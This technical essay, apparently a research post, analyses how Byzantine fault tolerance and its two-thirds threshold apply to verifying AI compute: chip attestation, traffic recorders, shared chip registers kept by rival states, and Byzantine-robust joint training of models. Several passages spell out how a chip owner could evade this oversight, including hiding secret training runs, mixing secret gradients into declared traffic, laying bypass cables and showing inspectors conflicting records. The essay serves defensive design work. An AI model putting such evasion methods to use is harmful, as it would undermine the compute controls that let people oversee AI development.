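*Improved Connectivity Condition for Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Hesterberg, Lincoln and Lynch, 2015) gives the simplest example. In a star network, a central node is linked to all the others, which have no links to one another. If every node knows that the centre is honest, the centre can announce a value and the rest can adopt it. This works even if all the other nodes are faulty.

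More generally, faulty nodes can disrupt a network if they control a cut, a set of nodes that all messages between two parts of the network must pass through. They cannot control a cut that includes a node everyone knows to be honest. *Resilient Dynamic Average Consensus based on Trusted agents* (2023) withstands any number of hostile nodes by using a connected backbone of trusted nodes, with every ordinary node linked directly to at least one of them. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) finds that a network with few links and a small set of trusted nodes can be as robust as one with many links.

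None of this contradicts the two-thirds theorem, which makes weaker assumptions. The trusted nodes here are honest in everything they do, whereas the theorem's trusted components only stop a node from equivocating. Hesterberg and colleagues also assume that messages arrive on time, while the theorem sets no deadline for them.

Training has a similar weak point, because accelerators that work on the same model have to exchange gradients. For example, an owner might want to train a secret model with a billion parameters on eight servers that have eight accelerators each and are connected only through a central switch. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is 2 gigabytes. With a standard method of combining gradients, each server sends about 2 × 7/8 × 2 = 3.5 gigabytes at every training step.

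Suppose first that four accelerators in each server can attest. Coverage is 50 percent, and the other 32 can train the secret model together. Their gradients pass through the switch, bypassing the attesting accelerators.

Now suppose that no accelerator can attest, but the verifier has a recorder on each of the eight cables to the switch. A secret run of 10,000 steps across all the servers would leave 35,000 gigabytes of unexplained traffic on every cable. To avoid this, the owner would have to keep each run inside one server. The eight H100s in a server can perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, which is 1/400 of the compute in a 10^25 FLOP run.

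To limit a secret run to eight accelerators by attestation alone, the verifier would need the other 56 to attest and account for all their work. Eight recorders limit a single run to the same size, although the owner could still do a separate small run on each server.

For the cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the verifier could record all traffic between 32 groups of 3,125, each just too small to complete a 10^25 FLOP run within 90 days. Recording the traffic between racks of 72 would leave a much larger margin, since one rack can perform only about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The verifier would then have to monitor about 1,390 racks, each with several cables, whereas the coverage formula requires 97,000 attesting chips.

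The recorders are useful only if the verifier can identify the traffic. An owner who is also running a declared training job could mix secret gradients with the declared ones. The verifier would then have to sample the records and rerun the work, as with the gateway. A training method that exchanged gradients only once every 500 steps would reduce the secret traffic in the example from 35,000 gigabytes per cable to 70, which would be harder to find in a sample. Cankaya and colleagues suggest recorders inside the cluster as an additional safeguard but leave the design to later work.

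The owner could also lay a cable that bypasses the recorders. One cable between two of the eight servers would allow a secret run on 16 accelerators, and enough extra cables would reconnect all 64. The verifier would have to inspect the building to find these cables.

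## Where a two-thirds rule does apply: records and training shared by rivals

The two-thirds threshold matters when several parties who distrust each other must agree on a decision without an authority to decide for them. Two examples are a register of chips that rival states keep together and a model that several owners train together.

### A register with no single keeper

*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on tamper-resistant processors for supervising AI chips, describes an international register that would list AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment. Inspectors would make random visits to check the entries. An international body could oversee parts of this system, each of the main states could do so independently, or both.

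States that don't trust a common body won't want a rival to hold the only copy of the register either. Each state could run its own server, and a new entry, such as an attestation or an inspection result, would become final once enough servers voted for it.

Equivocation here means showing different inspectors different histories. Suppose a state holds the only copy of the records and owns 4,000 H100s, originally at a northern site. It shows the northern inspectors records in which the chips moved south last month, and shows the southern inspectors records in which they never left the north. Each team finds no chips at its site, which matches the records it was shown. The chips are at a third site, where they could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in 72 days.

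With several servers, the state would have to get both histories accepted. The theorem's nodes here are the servers, and it determines how many hostile ones the register can tolerate. The share of accelerators that can attest does not affect that number.

| Servers | Servers with trusted components | Hostile servers the register survives |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 to 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 to 6 | 2 |
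| 9 | 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 to 8 | 3 |

Seven servers can tolerate three hostile members only if all seven have trusted components, because two quorums of four may share only one server, and it could be any of the seven. With nine servers, two quorums of six share at least three, so even if two servers lack trusted components, the overlap includes at least one server that has one.

Nine states that each run a server may find it easier to recruit a tenth state than to agree on trusted hardware, since adding one ordinary server increases the group's fault tolerance as much as putting trusted components in seven of the nine.

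The parties counted must be independent of each other. If three of the seven states are close allies, they could all turn hostile together, and the register would then need trusted components in every server. Two rival governments can't use this method by themselves, because two servers can't tolerate even one hostile member. They could use it with a third state if all three servers had trusted components.

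The states would also have to trust each other's components. Protecting nine servers is far easier than protecting 100,000 accelerators, but each server would probably be on the territory of a state that might want to break into it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of ways to identify and audit AI agents, describes a system in which Intel and AMD hardware can verify each other without shared trust infrastructure. That protects against a flaw in one company's product, but both companies are American.

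Aarne and Petrie suggest a design for two blocs that don't trust each other. Each bloc makes a security processor to the same specification, every output passes through both, and the device locks itself if the outputs differ. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. In a register server, this pair of processors could act as the trusted counter. Neither bloc could make the pair certify two histories without the other's help, but either could stop it from working, and a bloc that sabotaged its half of every server could halt the register.

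A treaty might separately require a two-thirds vote to change its rules. Aarne and Petrie discuss supermajorities for updating the rules that chips enforce. Such a threshold sets how much political support a change needs and is unrelated to the number of servers that need trusted hardware.

### Registers that don't need the threshold

One objection is that a register of chips is not urgent. Inspectors can wait days for a result, so the states could set a long deadline for messages and use a synchronous protocol with signatures. Nine servers would then tolerate four hostile members without trusted hardware.

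The broadcast protocol that Katz describes takes eight rounds with nine servers. If each round lasts a day, an entry takes eight days to become final, although the servers could process many entries at once. The greater drawback is that the guarantee holds only if messages arrive by the deadline. If a state can cut its rivals' connections for longer than a day, the honest servers may end up with different histories. A protocol designed for partial synchrony would instead have them stop until the connections recovered. Backup channels such as satellite links and couriers would make a one-day deadline more believable, but messages would be most likely to miss it during a political crisis.

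States could instead accept one verifier and let it keep the register, which would remove the need for agreement among servers. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. But all the states then depend on the keeper to be honest and to keep intruders out. Frazar, Winters and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Application of Shared Ledger Technology to Safeguards*, note that despite the agency's efforts to show that it is objective, some states still mistrust it, partly because it uses intelligence from other member states.

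That mistrust is one reason for interest in shared nuclear records. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, worked with Finland's nuclear regulator and the University of New South Wales on SLAFKA, which they describe as the first shared-ledger prototype for safeguarding nuclear material. They launched it in March 2020 and based it on Finland's existing central database. It is a precedent for the software more than for cooperation between rivals, since Finland is a single country. The Stimson Center's *Evaluating Member State Acceptance of Blockchain for Nuclear Safeguards* acknowledges that legal or political barriers could prevent states from using such a system even if it worked.

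A third alternative lets one untrusted operator keep the register and relies on inspectors to catch it cheating. The web already has a system like this, called Certificate Transparency. Browsers trust hundreds of organisations to issue the certificates that prove a website's identity. Certificate Transparency requires these organisations to enter every certificate in public logs, so that a website's owner can spot one that somebody else obtained in its name. Each log's operator signs fingerprints of the entire log. Anyone with an old fingerprint and a new one can check that the operator hasn't changed or removed any entries.

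*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) explains that this check compares the log only with what the same person saw earlier. An operator can therefore keep two versions of the log, show them to different people, and pass the check with both. Those people can detect the deception only by comparing what they have seen.

Inspectors could easily compare the versions of the record they were shown. Nine inspectorates form 36 pairs, and each pair could exchange a short fingerprint every day. Two conflicting fingerprints signed by the operator would prove that it had cheated. This doesn't require any particular fraction of honest servers, but the inspectors who saw different versions need a channel that the operator can't block. *Fortress* (2026) notes that transparency systems usually depend either on such comparisons or on a bulletin board that everyone trusts.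 A trusted bulletin board would require a common authority, which these states lack.

Matching fingerprints don't prove the register is complete. An operator could give an inspector a signed receipt for a damaging report and then leave the report out of the version everybody sees. Treitz modelled these systems formally and found that auditing the receipts removes the need for an honest log, but comparing versions doesn't. Google audits receipts from Chrome users who opt in. Browsers have to be careful because checking a certificate can reveal which sites a person visits, but an inspector can check a report's receipt without that problem.

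This third alternative would let the states detect a split but not prevent it. If the northern and southern inspectors compared fingerprints once a month, the 4,000 missing chips could perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP before anyone noticed the split. With daily comparisons, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, little enough to make late detection acceptable.

Late detection is a bigger problem if an entry leads to something irreversible. For example, the register might authorise a company to release a model's weights, which nobody can recall. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) describes an agreement protocol that resets the log and begins a recovery procedure when it detects conflicting histories. Recovery can restore a common record, but only by discarding at least one of those histories, and somebody may already have acted on it.

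Signed logs and regular comparisons therefore seem better for a plain inventory, since they are simpler and need no special hardware in the servers. Byzantine agreement, with its two-thirds threshold, is worth the added complexity when the states act on entries immediately and can't undo the results.

### Training a model without a coordinator

For the ten rival companies training one model together, the theorem covers only their agreement on which updates to include. They also have to stop harmful updates from damaging the model.

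A company can follow the voting rules but still make invalid contributions to the learning. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026) allows for such "lazy" participants. It assumes that fewer than a third of the voters are Byzantine, and normally doesn't count lazy participants among them.

Research on harmful updates began by assuming a trusted central server that collects and combines everyone's updates. The simplest method is to average them, but *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out that a single faulty machine can then skew the result by any amount. Suppose nine companies want to raise one of the model's parameters by 0.1 and the tenth submits −1,000. The average is about −100, while the median is still 0.1. Robust aggregation is the name for methods that, like the median, limit the influence of extreme updates. *Byzantine-Tolerant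 Machine Learning* (2017), an early paper on such methods, assumed that the server was reliable and noted that replicating it could remove the single point of failure.

With a trusted server, the usual requirement is that bad participants are a minority. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević et al., 2026) shows that the requirement depends on what the server has to guarantee. One strict guarantee is that the combined update is some weighted average of the honest ones. This takes more than (*d* + 1)*t* participants for a model with *d* parameters and *t* bad participants, so a model with a billion parameters would need over a billion companies to tolerate one bad company.

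A looser guarantee is practical. If each update is treated as a point in space, there is a smallest ball that contains all the honest points. Cambus and colleagues prove that if more than half of the participants are honest, the server can always choose a point within about 1.41 times the ball's radius of its centre. This limits how far dishonest companies can push the model in one step, though a point within that limit could still be harmful.

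If the companies have no server they all trust, they can replicate the server. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) does this, and requires *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 for the servers that hold the model and *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1 for the workers that compute the gradients. Its example has four servers, one of them Byzantine, and seven workers, three of them Byzantine. Trusted counters might reduce the number of servers if those servers ran an agreement protocol. Counters in the workers would not help, because a worker can do harm by sending the same bad gradient to every server.

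The machines that vote can be far fewer than those that train. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) estimates costs for 10,000 contributors, but in its example a committee of only seven nodes coordinates them and can tolerate two Byzantine members. Tolerating three would require trusted components in all seven committee members, but not in any of the contributors.

### Agreement first, then aggregation

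Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, built a system that handles both problems without a server or a deadline for messages. Each round of training works like this:

1. Every node trains the current model on its own data and sends its update to all the others.
2. The nodes repeat to each other what they received. An update counts as delivered only after *n* − *f* nodes have repeated the same version, so if a node sends conflicting versions, none of them collects enough support.
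3. The nodes vote on which delivered updates to use, and settle on a common set of at least *n* − *f*.
4. Each node scores the updates by how close they are to the others and how steady their sender has been over recent rounds. Nodes that equivocated score zero.
5. Each node adds up the updates, weighted by score. Since all honest nodes do the same calculation on the same set, they get identical models.

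In one comparison, they ran a version of the system that kept the agreement steps but left out the scoring. It did about as well as the full system when the bad nodes only equivocated, but clearly worse when they trained on deliberately mislabelled data, because every honest node had agreed on the same harmful updates.

With 10 nodes classifying small pictures of clothing, the full system reached 88.6 percent accuracy despite mislabelling by the bad nodes, compared with 89.1 percent with no bad nodes. A leading method without agreement averaged 82 percent under the same attack, and its nodes ended up with different models whose accuracy ranged from 75 to 87 percent. The experiments used small models and at most 13 nodes. Every node must communicate with every other, so going from 10 nodes to 100 would increase the number of directed links from 90 to 9,900. Li and colleagues leave larger groups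 to future work.

They require *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Trusted counters can relax this requirement for agreement, as they do for an ordinary log, but they don't keep bad updates out of the agreed set. If nine of the ten companies have trusted components, the group can agree on a set of updates despite four dishonest members. But those four might be silent, so the group has to be able to proceed with only six updates. If the silent companies are actually honest but slow, four of the six updates may be bad.

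By the same count that Castro and Liskov used, honest updates are sure to be a majority of any *n* − *f* updates only if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, with or without trusted counters. Even if all ten companies had trusted counters, honest updates would be sure to outnumber bad ones only if at most three companies were bad. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) reports matching limits for ByzSGD, which has no deadline for messages and tolerates a third of its servers and a third of its workers being Byzantine.

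The companies could get past this limit by setting a deadline. If all six honest updates reliably arrive in time, they outnumber the four bad ones. The companies could also run the whole training program inside a TEE and accept only attested updates, which would rule out invented gradients but not mislabelled data.

Some decentralised methods skip agreement. Each node repeatedly moves its model towards those of its neighbours, so the models become similar but aren't guaranteed to match. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) prove that when every node is connected to every other, such methods can't guarantee an improvement once a third of the nodes are Byzantine. Their practical method is guaranteed to work only up to a fifth. In sparser networks, the limit depends on how well the honest nodes are connected.

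The one-third figure in this result has a different source from the one in the theorem, since Gaucher and colleagues assume that messages arrive on time. They also assume that a bad node can send each neighbour a different value. Trusted counters could expose that, so the result's one-third limit might not hold for nodes with such counters, but the two-thirds threshold wouldn't necessarily replace it.

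### Large language models

In September 2025, *Go With The Flow* described research on training large language models among Byzantine nodes as non-existent. Two projects from March 2026 address such training, and both avoid the agreement problem by trusting something outside the group of workers.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with participants who could join and leave freely. Each was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs. A validator tests a sample of the updates by measuring how much each improves the model on small batches of data. An update that helps more on random data than on the participant's assigned data gets a negative score, since its sender may have copied somebody else's work. The validator then chooses which updates everyone will use, and a blockchain coordinates the participants.

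The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for the older LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster. The run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the European compute threshold, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The two-thirds theorem could apply to the computers that maintain the blockchain, if they met its assumptions, but not to the participants, who never vote on the updates. A group of rival states would have to ask who runs the validator.

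*SENTINEL* covers training in which each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next stage. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages compare each worker's output with a running average for that stage. The method worked with up to 176 workers and models of up to 4 billion parameters. It assumes that honest workers handle the first and last layers, and that fewer than half of the workers at every stage are malicious. If 100 workers are spread evenly over ten stages, five malicious workers at one stage, or 5 percent of the total, are enough to break the second assumption.

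### A test for designers

A designer can find out whether the two-thirds threshold governs a system by asking five questions:

1. To do harm, would a cheat have to make honest parties accept conflicting versions of something? A secret training run doesn't require this, so the threshold has no bearing on it.
2. Are there at least three independent parties, and is there good reason to think that only some would cheat together? Machines with one owner count as one party.
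3. Do the parties lack both an authority they all trust and a deadline that messages will reliably meet? If they have either, they can do without the trusted components.
4. Do they have to prevent conflicting decisions and also keep working while some members are hostile? If it is enough to discover a conflict later, they can compare signed logs. If they can afford to halt, fewer trusted components will do.
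5. Does each trusted component stop its owner from equivocating, and do the other parties believe that it does? An attestation of a chip's firmware is not enough unless that firmware enforces the rule.

If every answer is yes, the threshold applies, and the system can tolerate any number of hostile parties below the larger of *n*/3 and *m*/2. If the parties' contributions also have to be good, as in joint training, the designer must also calculate a limit for bad contributions and use the lower of the two limits.
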